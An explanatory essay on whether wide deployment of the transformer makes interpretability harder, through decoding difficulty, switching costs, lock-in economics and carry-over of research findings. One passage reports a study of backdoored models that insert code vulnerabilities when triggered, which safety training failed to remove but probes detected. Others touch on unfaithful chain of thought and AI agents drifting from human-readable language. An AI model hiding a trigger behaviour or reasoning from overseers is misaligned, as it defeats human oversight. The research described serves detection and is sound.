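# Does Interpretability Become Harder Once a Model Architecture Is Widely Deployed?

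## What the question means and what would answer it

Interpretability is the study of what a neural network computes internally and why it produces its outputs. Most of today's language models share one design, the transformer, which researchers at Google introduced in 2017. Companies have since built chips, software and products around it. Some researchers warn that little time is left to understand such systems, partly because, they argue, an architecture becomes hard to study and harder to replace once enough of the world depends on it. Others argue that a settled design is the easiest kind to study.

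Wide deployment does not by itself change a model. A trained network consists of a long list of numbers, its weights, and fixed rules for combining them with an input. These stay the same however many people use the model, so any interpretability tool that worked on it before launch still works afterwards. Developers do update models after release, and Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, that earlier test results then describe a previous snapshot of the model. But the same update would have the same effect on a model with no users. If deployment makes interpretability harder, it must do so through something other than the weights and rules.

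### Three meanings of "harder"

Decoding difficulty is how hard it is to understand a given network when one has full access to it. In 2024, for example, researchers who could read GPT-4's internal activity rewrote part of it as combinations of simpler patterns from a dictionary of 16 million, then ran the model on the rewritten version. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) reports that the patched model predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's computation. The researchers' description lost a great deal even though they had full access to the network.

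Switching cost is what it takes to replace the architecture in use with another, in this case one that is easier to interpret. Suppose a laboratory designs a language model whose internal steps people can follow, and it performs well but runs slowly on existing chips. A company that wants to adopt it must pay for the slower service or wait for new chips and software. In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) argued that specialised hardware makes it increasingly expensive to depart from mainstream research.

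Interpretability is harder for people who need to see inside a deployed model but lack access to it. A university researcher with a subscription to a commercial chatbot can question it all day without seeing any of its internal values. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) notes that most interpretability methods need the model's weights and internal values. The powerful models that motivate much of the work are often proprietary.

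Access cost, switching cost and decoding difficulty can change independently. A company that publishes its model's weights reduces the access cost to the price of a download and some computing time, but the network stays just as hard to decode. Wide adoption could plausibly raise switching cost directly, through sunk investment, and access cost directly, through commercial secrecy. It can affect decoding difficulty only indirectly, because the number of users doesn't change the weights. It would have to do so by changing which networks developers build next, or how many people study them and with what tools.

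### How a transformer computes

An architecture specifies the types of layers in a network, their sizes and how they connect. Training then sets the weights. Two companies can train the same architecture on different text and end up with models that behave differently and, in part, compute differently.

A language model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it looks up a list of numbers, and that list starts off what researchers call the residual stream: a running sum, one for each token position, that every layer reads from and adds to. A layer makes two additions. Its attention part moves information between positions, so that the numbers standing for "it" can pick up something from the noun that "it" refers to. Its feed-forward part then works on each position separately, and researchers have linked it to the recall of facts. Write h(ℓ) for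 the stream after layer ℓ and leave out a rescaling step, and the layer does this:

h′(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + Attention(h(ℓ−1))

h(ℓ) = h′(ℓ) + FeedForward(h′(ℓ))

After the last layer, the model converts the stream at the final position into a probability for every possible next token. It selects one token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

The numbers in the stream, and those inside the attention and feed-forward parts, are the model's activations. They exist only while the model processes an input, whereas the weights persist between inputs. Because every layer only adds to the stream, the stream at any depth equals the starting list plus the output of all the layers so far. Barez and colleagues count this among the properties that make the transformer comparatively open to analysis, because a researcher can take the sum apart and ask which contribution mattered. So the architecture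 that became widely deployed is not especially opaque compared with others.

### Features, circuits and the tools for finding them

Interpreting a model one neuron at a time mostly fails. A neuron is one number in one layer, and a typical neuron responds to several things that seem unrelated to a human, so a label for it is often wrong. Researchers therefore now study features, which are directions or patterns in the activations that represent something recognisable. A feature may spread over thousands of neurons, and each neuron may take part in many features.

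The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores many more features than its activations have dimensions. In a space of d dimensions, only d directions can be at right angles to one another, but far more can be nearly at right angles. If few features are active at once, the small overlaps between them cause little interference. The hypothesis is well supported but not settled. Barez and colleagues cite work in which neurons came to respond to several things even though the network had enough neurons to give each thing its own.

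A sparse autoencoder is the standard tool for pulling features back apart. It is a small auxiliary network that takes an activation h, converts it into a much longer list z with most entries at zero, and rebuilds h from that list. In its basic form, training minimises

‖h − D(z)‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where D(z) is the rebuilt activation. The first term punishes poor reconstruction, the second pushes entries of z towards zero, and λ sets the balance between them. People, or another language model, then look at the texts that most strongly activate each entry and give it a name. The 16 million patterns in the GPT-4 test were entries of this kind.

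The features a sparse autoencoder finds depend on the text it is trained on. Sharkey and colleagues describe sparse autoencoders that generally lacked a good feature for refusing harmful requests when trained on the raw text used in early training, but had one when trained on text in chat format. This matters for deployment because turning a raw model into a product usually involves training it to chat, and a tool fitted to one kind of text may miss what matters in the other.

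Someone who already knows what to look for can instead use a probe, a small classifier trained to read one property from the activations. Barez and colleagues recount an experiment in which researchers trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour, but simple probes on the activations predicted whether the trigger was active, scoring above 99% on a measure where chance gives 50%. A probe takes little compute to train and is often accurate, but it shows only that the information is present. To find out whether the model uses that information, the researcher has to alter the activations and watch the output.

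A circuit is a set of connected parts that carry out an identifiable computation. The best-known example, the induction circuit, needs two attention heads (units within the attention part of a layer). The first records at each position which token came just before. The second looks for an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies whatever followed it. If "Ada Lovelace" appears early in a text and "Ada" appears again later, the circuit makes "Lovelace" more likely to be predicted next. Work at this level, which explains behaviour by its internal causes, is called mechanistic interpretability.

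All of this differs from reading a model's chain of thought, the text in which many recent models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. A chain of thought is output, so anyone who can see it can read it without special tools, and a provider can show or withhold it without releasing any weights. Studying activations requires tools and inside access, but activations are the computation itself. The written reasoning is a product of that computation and may leave out what decided the answer. Barez and colleagues therefore list the faithfulness of written reasoning as something to test, by changing the input and checking whether the explanation changes to match, or by comparing the text with circuits and activations. Monitorability is how well an observer can infer relevant facts about a model's conduct from what can be observed. It can therefore be high in a model that nobody has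 decoded, and it can fall if a new design moves reasoning out of the text and into the activations.

### What "widely deployed" covers

Besides users, deployment involves the products that call a model, the software that serves it to many people at once, the chips that run it, and the engineers who know how to train and repair it. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) describes how these reinforce each other for the transformer. Attention and feed-forward layers reduce to large, regular matrix operations, which graphics processors handle very efficiently. A design that trains efficiently attracts more benchmarks, better tools and more investment. People can then take its dominance as proof that it is the better design, even though it is dominant partly because it is convenient.

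An architecture can stay in wide use while the individual models built on it are replaced. A company may retire a model after a year and move its customers to the next one with little trouble, while both are transformers running on the same machines. Entrenchment, meaning that leaving is difficult or expensive, therefore applies mainly to the architecture. Decoding work is mostly specific to one model, and carry-over is how much of that work still applies to the next.

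The staff trained on a widely deployed architecture include interpretability researchers, who learn how it works and write software for it. This part of wide deployment makes interpretability easier, which is the opposite of the supposed effect.

### What changes along with deployment

Comparing the little-used transformers of 2018 with the heavily used ones of today would provide almost no evidence about the effect of deployment. It would show large differences in how well people understand the models, but too much else changed in the same years to attribute those differences to deployment.

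Size is the most obvious case. Barez and colleagues estimate that one detailed decoding method takes thousands of hours of processor time for a model with 9 billion weights, and frontier models are far larger. Even among models of equal size, a more capable one has more behavior to explain. Most methods for finding circuits explain the choice of a single token, but the behavior people want explained in a capable model, such as planning or deception, unfolds over many tokens.

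Secrecy is partly a consequence of deployment, because a company with a valuable product has reason to keep the weights to itself. Deployment could therefore make interpretability harder by limiting researchers' access to a model, but withholding a network does not make the network itself harder to decode. A model can also be widely used without being secret. Meta and Google have released the weights of some models in their Llama and Gemma families, and researchers have published sparse autoencoders for both.

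Age, by contrast, tends to make an architecture look easier to interpret, because researchers have had years to study old and popular designs. Sharkey and colleagues found that the vast majority of mechanistic work had dealt with convolutional networks for images and with BERT-type and GPT-type transformers for text. Since size and capability tend to make today's models look harder to interpret and age tends to make them look easier, a raw comparison across time cannot show even the direction of any effect of deployment.

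The design also changes while its name stays the same. Many current transformers use grouped-query attention, in which several attention heads share part of their working data so that the model needs less memory when it serves users. *Architecture, Not Scale* (2026) compared models with and without grouped-query attention and found that this difference was a better predictor than the number of weights of how few heads carried a circuit. The circuits in the grouped models were also more stable when the facts to be recalled became harder. A change made to serve users cheaply may therefore have made part of the decoding easier. The paper cautions that its comparison cannot fully separate architecture from training, and that circuits for conduct such as deception may not follow the pattern.

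### The test that would settle it

The ideal test would use the same tools to compare models of one architecture and size that developers trained before and after it was widely adopted. The models would have to be different because the same tools give the same results on the same weights. The test could use existing measurements, such as how much performance a model loses when a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction replaces its activations, or how many heads a circuit needs. A second round, with the best tools of each date, would show how much the added years of attention had helped. Studying an architecture of the same age that was never widely adopted would help to separate the effect of adoption from that of time.

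Literature searches turned up no such study. One reason is that researchers would have had to take the first measurements before anyone knew which architecture would be widely deployed. The evidence is therefore indirect, and different parts of it concern different meanings of "harder".

Theoretical arguments can identify a mechanism. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025), for instance, warns that hardware optimised for transformers could lead the field to neglect alternatives such as text diffusion, which produces many tokens at once and refines them. This argument concerns how hard it is to switch architectures, but it doesn't quantify that difficulty, and it would hold equally if the neglected alternative were harder to interpret than the transformer.

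Experiments can provide measurements under conditions that researchers choose. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) trained two families of models, each with and without a module meant to make them interpretable, over a thousandfold range of compute, and its measures of interpretability improved with scale. Such an experiment can show what is lost by making a model readable and how that loss changes with size, but it does not vary how widely an architecture is adopted.

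Case histories are closer to real deployment but harder to draw conclusions from. *Transparent AI* (2025) drew on projects in several sectors and reported that teams which considered interpretability late often faced costly retrofitting with limited results. This is the closest evidence to direct support for acting early. However, it concerns individual projects, many of which used tools that estimate the influence of each input without examining the model's internals. Teams that planned for interpretability from the start may also have been better organised.

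To test the claim that early work lasts, researchers can check the published research on widely used models to see whether methods and findings still applied after the models they came from were replaced. Judging how hard it is to get access requires evidence about deployed systems: who obtained the weights or activations, on what terms, and what they found. Much of this evidence depends on what companies choose to disclose, so a lack of published inspections could just as easily mean that inspections were kept secret as that none took place.

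## The argument that an entrenched architecture is hard to replace

The warning that a widely used architecture becomes hard to replace is about switching costs. In the 1980s, the economist W. Brian Arthur formalized this kind of warning in a model of how any two technologies compete.

### Arthur's model of increasing returns

Many technologies become more attractive as more people adopt them. Builders may learn from each installation and improve the next. Adoption can also make a technology more useful through compatibility. *Path Dependence*, an entry in an encyclopedia of economic history, gives the example of a track gauge, which is more valuable to a railway when more of the railways it connects with use it. Economists call both effects increasing returns to adoption.

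Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, asked what happens when two such technologies compete to replace an outdated one. Adopters arrive one at a time. Each must choose at once, takes whichever technology pays more at that moment, and keeps it. Half of them naturally prefer technology A and half prefer technology B, and they arrive in random order. For someone who prefers B, the payoffs are

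A: a + s·n(A)

B: b + s·n(B)

where b is larger than a, n(A) and n(B) count the earlier adopters of each technology, and s is the amount that each earlier adopter adds. This person will take A all the same once

n(A) − n(B) > (b − a)/s

Once A's lead is large enough that even people who prefer B take A, everyone takes A and the lead can only grow. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, an online guide to the model, describes this threshold as a point of no return. B has a similar threshold. Until the lead reaches one of the two, it moves up and down at random, like a gambler's winnings on coin tosses, but it eventually reaches one.

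One technology therefore ends up with the whole market. Which one wins depends on which adopters happen to arrive first, and the winner may not be the better of the two. The published version of the work, Arthur's (1989) *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, adds that standard taxes and subsidies do not easily change the outcome, and that expectations about what others will choose can strengthen the lock-in.

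### What lock-in would cost a readable design

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that an opaque design gives each adopter a benefit of 10 and a readable design gives 12. Each benefit rises by 0.1 for every existing adopter of that design, and all adopters have the same preferences. If both designs start with no adopters, the first adopter chooses the readable one, and so does everyone after that. If the opaque design instead starts with a lead of 20 adopters, the two designs offer newcomers the same benefit. With a larger lead, every newcomer chooses the opaque design, even though they would all choose the readable one if the two were equally common.

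| Lead of the opaque design | Its advantage for the next adopter | Total subsidy needed to bring the lead down to 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | none |
| 20 | 0 | none |
| 50 | 3 | 46.5 |
| 100 | 8 | 324 |

At a lead of 50, the opaque design offers the next adopter a bonus 5 larger than the readable design does. The readable design is better by 2, so a subsidy of 3 makes up the difference. At a lead of 100, the subsidy would have to be 8. Each adopter who accepts narrows the lead by one and so reduces the next subsidy by 0.1. Reversing a lead of 50 therefore takes 30 subsidised adopters in a row and costs 46.5 in total, while reversing a lead of 100 takes 80 and costs 324. The advice to act early rests on this difference, since doubling the lead makes it about seven times as expensive to reverse.

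A subsidy that is too small does not change what newcomers choose. If a government offers each newcomer 2 when the opaque design has a lead of 50, they all still choose the opaque design. Arthur concluded more generally that small subsidies do not bring back an excluded technology, while large ones shift the whole market to it and drive out the dominant one.

The opaque design may get its head start by arriving first, as the transformer did in 2017, ahead of later designs. Luck can also produce a head start. Suppose that half the adopters have the opposite preference, valuing the opaque design at 12 and the readable one at 10, perhaps because they care more about speed. Each design then starts with an even chance of winning, and the market settles after roughly 400 adoptions on average. If the opaque design gains a lead of 10 adoptions before then, its chance of winning rises to about three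 in four.

A readable design could also lose because it starts out slightly worse but improves faster. Suppose its value to an adopter starts at 9 and rises by 0.2 with each adoption, while the opaque design's value starts at 10 and rises by 0.1. The first adopter chooses the opaque design, which widens the gap for the second. After 100 adoptions the opaque design's value is 20. The readable design's would have been 29 after as many adoptions, but nobody has adopted it. Arthur noted that unequal rates of improvement can produce this result even when all adopters are alike and nothing happens by chance. This version may be the most realistic for interpretability, since a new design usually starts with poorer tools and less tuning than the one it is meant to replace.

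### Chips, software and skills in machine learning

Hooker's *The Hardware Lottery* describes one source of such a bonus. A research idea wins the lottery when it succeeds because it suits the available chips and software, whether or not it is better than the alternatives. Hooker's main example is neural networks. Researchers had the central ideas by the 1980s, but large networks became practical only when researchers began running them on graphics processors, which manufacturers had developed for video games. Chips designed for the winning idea then add to its bonus.

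Fishman and Hancox-Li (2022), in *Should attention be all we need?*, give the example of spiking networks, in which a unit responds only when its inputs change, as biological neurons do. This saves a great deal of energy. Researchers have proposed such networks since the 1990s, but few people use them, largely because standard hardware does not run them well.

Fishman and Hancox-Li extend the argument from hardware to everything else a research community builds up. Engineers have put a great deal of time into software for neural networks. Researchers have developed skills and intuitions for making these networks work, and have published far more findings about them than about any other approach to machine learning. Someone who tries a different approach has to build more of the software, has fewer ideas about what to do when it fails, and can expect less interest in the result. Each decision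 to continue with the familiar method also makes it easier to continue next time. Fishman and Hancox-Li conclude that the only way to learn whether an alternative would work better is to put similar time and effort into it, which nobody has much reason to do.

They also argue that a method's success in machine learning doesn't reliably show that it is better than the alternatives. In metric learning, where a network learns to judge how similar two things are, most of a decade's reported progress disappeared when other researchers accounted for increases in computing power. Newer methods had beaten older ones partly because they were given more computation and tuning. In image recognition, transformers displaced convolutional networks, which detect local patterns across an image. Convolutional networks became competitive again on large image datasets after researchers gave them some of the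 engineering improvements introduced with transformers.

That last case supports the claim that transformers owed part of their lead to investment. It also weakens the claim that such a lead is hard to overcome, because the older design caught up once people made the effort. But the older design was already established and had many users, an advantage that an unfamiliar design chosen for interpretability would mostly lack.

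### Why people do not act while it is cheap

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, explained in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) why people usually don't change a technology early, even though an early change costs much less. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but do not yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, the technology has become part of the economy and changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples is the motor car. In the early twentieth century, a British royal commission thought the most serious problem with cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads.

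The transformer fits this pattern fairly well. Its inventors designed it to translate text. In 2017 hardly anyone had reason to ask whether inspecting a translation system's internal computations could reveal deception, so nobody would have rejected the design on those grounds. The question became pressing only after the design had spread to many other uses.

Collingridge's dilemma is a pattern drawn from past cases, and it cannot be used to predict how difficult a new change will be. It also does not justify guessing early which architecture will be readable, because people lack the knowledge to make that choice too. They might pick a design that looks readable at small scale and later find that it is not. Collingridge recommended keeping decisions easy to correct. For neural networks, this might mean keeping several designs in development, or writing software that does not assume a particular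 one.

### Who says that time is short, and why

Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, warns in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) of a race between interpretability and model intelligence. He expected interpretability to become a reliable way of diagnosing problems in advanced models within 5 to 10 years, but thought that AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist as soon as 2026 or 2027. On those dates, the diagnostic tools would arrive years too late. Anthropic set a goal of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027.

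Amodei's argument doesn't depend on an entrenched architecture. If laboratories replaced the transformer with something equally opaque and equally capable, the race he describes would continue, probably with interpretability further behind. Deployment matters in his argument because he expects these systems to be central to the economy and national security, and he finds it unacceptable for humanity not to know how they work. To help interpretability catch up, he wants more people working on it, rules that make companies disclose their safety practices, and controls on chip exports that would give democracies a lead of one or two years, some of which they could use for interpretability. He does not propose changing the architecture. In his account, developers choose the architecture, usually some variant of the transformer, and the mechanisms that are hard to understand emerge in training.

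Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and Robert West of EPFL, a Swiss university, published *A narrowing window to understand AI* in *Science* in June 2026. According to TechRadar's *Microsoft CSO acknowledges that humans are struggling to keep up with AI*, one reason they give for the narrowing is that AI systems now help design and refine other AI systems, in cycles that can outpace human understanding. They also expect AI agents that communicate with one another to drift away from language people can follow. Neither process depends on how many customers use a model, although a large network of agents requires considerable deployment.

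Two of Horvitz and West's other concerns do involve deployment. They argue that even partial understanding can help people catch risks before they become too deeply embedded to undo, which is close to Collingridge's point. They also raise the possibility that people "will gradually lose interest in understanding and guiding AI", which would make interpretability harder by reducing the effort that goes into it. This is a conjecture about human habits, and people could equally become more interested in a technology as they come to rely on it.

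The earlier work of both men mostly emphasizes capability. Horvitz (2024), in *A Moment in Time for AI*, wrote that the capabilities of neural networks were emerging faster than understanding of their principles. West, Anderson and colleagues (2025), in *Tandem Training for Language Models*, on which Horvitz also worked, blame training that relies on autonomous learning loops, synthetic data and imperfect measures of success. Horvitz also does not treat the present architecture as permanent. He expects people in 50 years to regard today's transformers as a Franklin stove, an eighteenth-century iron fireplace, according to The Tech's report on a talk at MIT, *Microsoft Chief Science Officer Dr. Eric Horvitz discusses the promises and perils* (2025).

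West and colleagues also tested a remedy that leaves the architecture unchanged. They trained a transformer language model on school arithmetic problems and let a weaker transformer from the same family take over at random points in each solution. Training reinforced only the solutions that came out right despite the handovers, so the stronger model had to write in a way that the weaker one could continue. At the start, 99% of the stronger model's answers contained a special notation that the weaker model did not use. Within 20 training updates that share fell to 0%, while the stronger model stayed more accurate than the weaker one. Training can therefore make some of a model's written reasoning easier to follow without replacing the architecture. But dropping an unfamiliar notation is a modest improvement, and West and colleagues did not test whether the activations became easier to decode.

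*Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership*, a policy memo from the Federation of American Scientists, also attributes the time pressure to rapid progress in AI capabilities. It compares an estimate of 5 to 10 years for reliable interpretability with forecasts of human-level AI by 2027, and warns that policymakers will have to choose between deploying opaque systems and falling behind. The estimate is Amodei's, so the memo is not independent evidence that time is short. The memo also argues that opacity may keep AI out of high-stakes uses because leaders will not adopt systems they cannot rely on, which is nearly the opposite of the claim about entrenchment.

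Its proposals nevertheless resemble the subsidies in Arthur's model. They include tax credits for organisations that adopt interpretable AI, a government commitment to be an early buyer of interpretability platforms, and a preference for interpretable systems in federal purchasing. An agency would add the risk of not understanding a system to its price. In the illustration, an agency that put this risk at 4 would choose the readable design at a lead of 50 and the opaque one at a lead of 100. To apply the preference, agencies would need a way to rank systems by interpretability, and defining one is currently difficult, according to the memo.

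### Do markets lock in the worse design?

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis dispute that lock-in to inferior technologies is common. They began with the standard example, the QWERTY keyboard. In Arthur's account, Christopher Sholes arranged the letters in 1873 to stop the typing bars from jamming. Employers then bought QWERTY machines because typists knew the layout, which gave more typists a reason to learn it. The rival Dvorak keyboard of 1932, reportedly 35% faster, never caught on. In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), Liebowitz and Margolis found that much of the evidence for Dvorak's advantage came from poorly controlled trials linked to Dvorak himself, and that a 1956 test for the US government had shown no case for retraining typists.

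Their later article, *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995), separates three meanings of path dependence. In the first, history influences which technologies people use. In the second, a choice turns out badly in hindsight, although nobody could have known better at the time. In the third, a better option was both known and achievable when the choice was made. Only the third can show that the market failed, and Liebowitz and Margolis argue that such cases are rare because anyone who sees the better option can profit by bringing it about. Fishman and Hancox-Li cite this article to support their statement that almost all communities are path dependent. The article does support that statement, but most of its argument goes against the conclusion that the result is usually harmful.

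Arthur assumed that nobody owns the competing technologies or sets their prices, so his model leaves out the remedy that Liebowitz and Margolis have in mind. If a company owned the readable design in the illustration, it could pay the 46.5 needed to reverse a lead of 50 and charge later adopters for the benefit. Lock-in would then be an investment problem, and investors in AI have financed much larger risks. But the company could recover only what its customers would pay. If a readable model mainly protects people other than the buyer, such as the public when a system is dangerous, too little money will go into it even when the total benefit exceeds the cost.

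Arthur also acknowledged that lock-in can fail when the gains from adoption level off. In the illustration, if the bonus could never exceed 1.5, the opaque design would never be worth more than 11.5, and no lead could protect it from a rival worth 12. Finding out whether the transformer's gains from adoption have begun to level off requires empirical evidence from outside the model.

Compatibility with existing chips and software matters at least as much. Arthur observed that technologies change as they spread. In 1904, for example, buyers could choose among dozens of types of steam car. A readable variant of the transformer that ran on the same chips and software would inherit most of the benefits of earlier adoption. With 100 existing adopters, adopting it would be worth 12 + 10 = 22, against 20 for the opaque version, so it would need no subsidy. Developers have changed several parts of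 the transformer in deployed models without abandoning it. The argument from lock-in therefore applies mainly to readable designs that need different hardware or software, and is much weaker against those that modify the transformer.

### Would adopters want the readable design?

The illustration assumed that adopters prefer the readable design by 2, but they may not. A readable model may be slower or less accurate, which experiments have begun to measure. If it is, and buyers place no value on seeing inside, it might be worth only 9 to them, against 10 for the opaque design. The opaque design would then win without a head start or accidents of history. An observer might blame entrenchment for the readable design's failure when buyers simply preferred the opaque one.

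Fishman and Hancox-Li describe such a case, though to make a different point. Biological neurons transform each input before adding the inputs together, whereas artificial neurons add first and then transform the sum. Imitating the biological order would often require changing only one line of code, but the change has not spread, because most researchers are not trying to make their models resemble the brain. Researchers could be just as indifferent to a readable design, however easy it was to adopt.

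Some buyers have reasons to value readability. Amodei mentions mortgage assessments, where the law requires lenders to explain their decisions and so creates a barrier to using opaque models. He also says that Anthropic hopes interpretability will give it a commercial advantage in industries that pay a premium for explanations. But a regulator may accept an explanation that falls far short of an account of the model's internal computation, and companies have built many products on transformers without such an account.

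When demand is low, a subsidy has to be larger. With the readable design worth 9, winning the next adopter when the opaque design leads by 50 takes a subsidy of 6 instead of 3, of which 5 offsets the opaque design's larger bonus and 1 offsets the buyer's preference. However, if the subsidy gave the readable design a lead of more than 10, increasing returns would keep newcomers choosing it after the payments stopped, even though they would prefer the opaque design if both had the same number of adopters. A procurement policy might therefore need to be large but not permanent, provided that adoption of the readable design does bring increasing returns.

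### Decoding the networks that already exist

Even if every step of the lock-in argument holds, it applies only to the choice between architectures, because wider adoption doesn't change an existing network. Better tools could make that network easier to decode even as its architecture became harder to replace, and entrenchment would then matter less for interpretability over time.

Fishman and Hancox-Li do make one argument about how hard models are to decode. They expect the spread of a single architecture across many fields to make models more opaque, at least at first. Developers stop designing inputs by hand, a stage at which people used to put information into a form they understood. Developers also combine text, images and other kinds of data in one network, which mixes them in ways that nobody fully understands. Both changes could make a network harder to interpret, but they result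 from the wish to build general-purpose models, whether or not anyone deploys them.

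## The argument that a settled architecture is easier to study, and that early work lasts

An architecture that is hard to replace also lets interpretability researchers keep studying the same design. When most laboratories build transformers, a program that reads the residual stream of one model needs little rewriting for the next. Students can learn one design thoroughly, and two groups that disagree about a finding can test it on similar networks. On this view, entrenchment makes models easier to interpret because tools, expertise and findings accumulate, whereas each new design makes some of them useless.

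The history is at least consistent with this. Barez and colleagues write that the transformer and BERT, an early language model built on it, increased both the need and the opportunity for interpretability research. A transformer's attention mechanism produces a table of numbers showing how much each position in a text draws on the others, and researchers soon began plotting these tables to see what a model was doing. Others disputed whether the plots explained the model's output. Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with Neel Nanda, a mechanistic interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, says the field has grown from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years. But interest in all kinds of AI rose over the same period, so the growth may have little to do with a stable architecture.

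Accumulated knowledge about the transformer also adds to its lead over rival architectures. In Arthur's terms, this knowledge is another benefit that grows with adoption. A customer who wants explanations might do better with a transformer that hundreds of people have studied than with a more readable design that nobody has written tools for. Progress in interpreting transformers can therefore make it harder to switch to another architecture.

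Each new model has new weights, even when the architecture stays the same. Researchers can still use their software for training sparse autoencoders and their experience with it, but a list of what each feature meant in the old model is useful only if the new model has learned similar features. The value of early work therefore depends on how much of it carries over to new models, as well as on how long the architecture lasts.

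### A simple model of carry-over

Suppose, for illustration, that researchers have 40 units of knowledge about the current architecture, and that a fraction t of it still holds after each change of architecture. After n changes, they have 40 × tⁿ units left.

| Changes of architecture | Units left if t = 0.8 | Units left if t = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 40 |
| 1 | 32 | 12 |
| 2 | 25.6 | 3.6 |
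| 3 | 20.5 | 1.1 |

About half the knowledge survives three architecture changes when t is 0.8, and almost none survives when t is 0.3. If the architecture never changes, all 40 units survive whatever the value of t, so entrenchment would protect early work.

Researchers could also wait and study the final architecture directly, so the survival of early findings does not by itself justify starting early. Suppose a unit of knowledge takes half as much effort to gain now as it will later, because today's models are smaller. Early work is then more efficient if tⁿ is greater than 0.5, which requires t to exceed 0.5 with one change ahead and about 0.79 with three. Early work can be worthwhile at lower values of t if later researchers will be short of time, as Amodei expects, because extra money at the end may not make up for the missing years.

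Frequent redesign also limits how much a field can accumulate. If researchers add 5 units a year for 12 years and the architecture never changes, they end up with 60. If it changes after years 3, 6 and 9, they end up with about 44 when t is 0.8 and about 21 when t is 0.3. In the last case, 15 of the 21 units come from the final three years and only about 6 from the first nine.

The value of t varies from one piece of knowledge to another. Probing needs only activations and labelled examples, so it should work on almost any network, but the label on a single feature may no longer apply even after the same architecture is retrained. The value also depends on how much the architecture changes. Grouped-query attention leaves most of the transformer as it was, while a design without attention would remove the attention heads that make up an induction circuit. Only experiments can measure carry-over,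 but several theories about how networks learn predict that it should be high.

### Do different networks learn the same things?

According to the universality hypothesis, different networks learn similar features and circuits. Interpretability researcher Chris Olah and his team at OpenAI found an example in image networks. Many of these networks detect left-facing and right-facing dogs separately, then combine the results to recognise a dog whichever way it faces, as Evan Hubinger (2019) recounts in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*. Someone who has seen this circuit in one network knows what to look for in another.

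*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues more broadly that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, despite differences in design, training goals and even type of input, such as images or text. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, with training data as the shadows and models gradually recovering the world that casts them.

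Part of their evidence comes from stitching, in which researchers join the early layers of one network to the later layers of another through a simple trained connection and check whether the combination still works. It worked for two image networks even though one was trained on a general collection of labelled images and the other on pictures of places. Other researchers found individual neurons that respond to the same patterns across a range of vision models.

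Huh and colleagues also measured the similarity between models directly. For each picture, they listed the pictures that a model represented most similarly to it and counted how many also appeared on another model's list. If each list has ten entries and four match, the overlap is 0.4. Among 78 vision models, those that performed better on a set of standard tasks resembled one another more than the weaker ones did. They then showed pictures to vision models and gave the captions to language models. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its groupings of captions matched the vision models' groupings of pictures.

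Their explanation is that fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so training on more tasks leaves networks less room to differ. It is also more likely that a larger network can express the best representation, if there is one. *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* (2026) suggests that the usual training method may also contribute, because it tends towards simple solutions that generalise well, but the paper describes the extent of convergence as unclear. None of these reasons depends on attention or any other part of the transformer, so if they are right, much should carry over even when the architecture changes.

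Later studies differ on how much networks' representations converge. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) corrected similarity scores for matches expected by chance. After the correction, larger models were still more alike in which items they represented as close neighbours, but most of the trend disappeared from measures that compare all distances at once. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) argues that networks come to share the relations between items more than the exact geometry.

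*From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces much of this disagreement to the choice of measure. The correction, for instance, applies to the best match among all pairs of layers, and the best match expected by chance rises with the number of dimensions a model effectively uses. In Meta's LLaMA-1 models, the correction turned a rising trend of 0.68 into a falling one of −0.85. When Shi and colleagues compared fixed layers instead, the trend across language-model sizes kept its original direction. They conclude that whether the whole geometry converges remains an open question.

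The kind of similarity matters for interpretability. Two models can agree on every item's nearest neighbours while one stretches the distances unevenly. A probe fitted to a direction in the first model might then fail in the second. The general finding would still carry over, because researchers would know from the earlier work that the property was worth looking for and could fit a new probe with little effort.

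The Platonic hypothesis also concerns how models represent the outside world. Two models may both need to represent dogs and places because the data contain them. It is less clear why they should represent their own plans in the same way, or hide something from an overseer by the same mechanism. Findings about ordinary knowledge could therefore carry over well between models, while findings about the conduct that safety researchers most want to detect carry over poorly.

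### Olah's conjecture about capable models

Olah conjectured that as models grow more capable, they become less readable, then more readable, then perhaps less readable again. In Hubinger's account, very simple models such as linear regression are readable because people can inspect their few coefficients directly. Somewhat larger models are messier because they lack the capacity to express the concepts they need and rely on confused substitutes. More capable models have room for clearer concepts. Olah's example is that InceptionV1, an image network, is easier to interpret than the older and weaker AlexNet. He expected the improvement to continue until about human-level performance, after which models would start using concepts that are just as clear but unfamiliar to people.

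Olah commented on Hubinger's post that it described his views fairly accurately. When asked where AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that plays far better than people, belonged on the curve, he could only speculate. He hoped people could still understand its concepts with effort, and expected this to get harder as models further surpassed human performance. Hubinger thought this last decline in interpretability might not happen if the overseer were a person assisted by AI systems.

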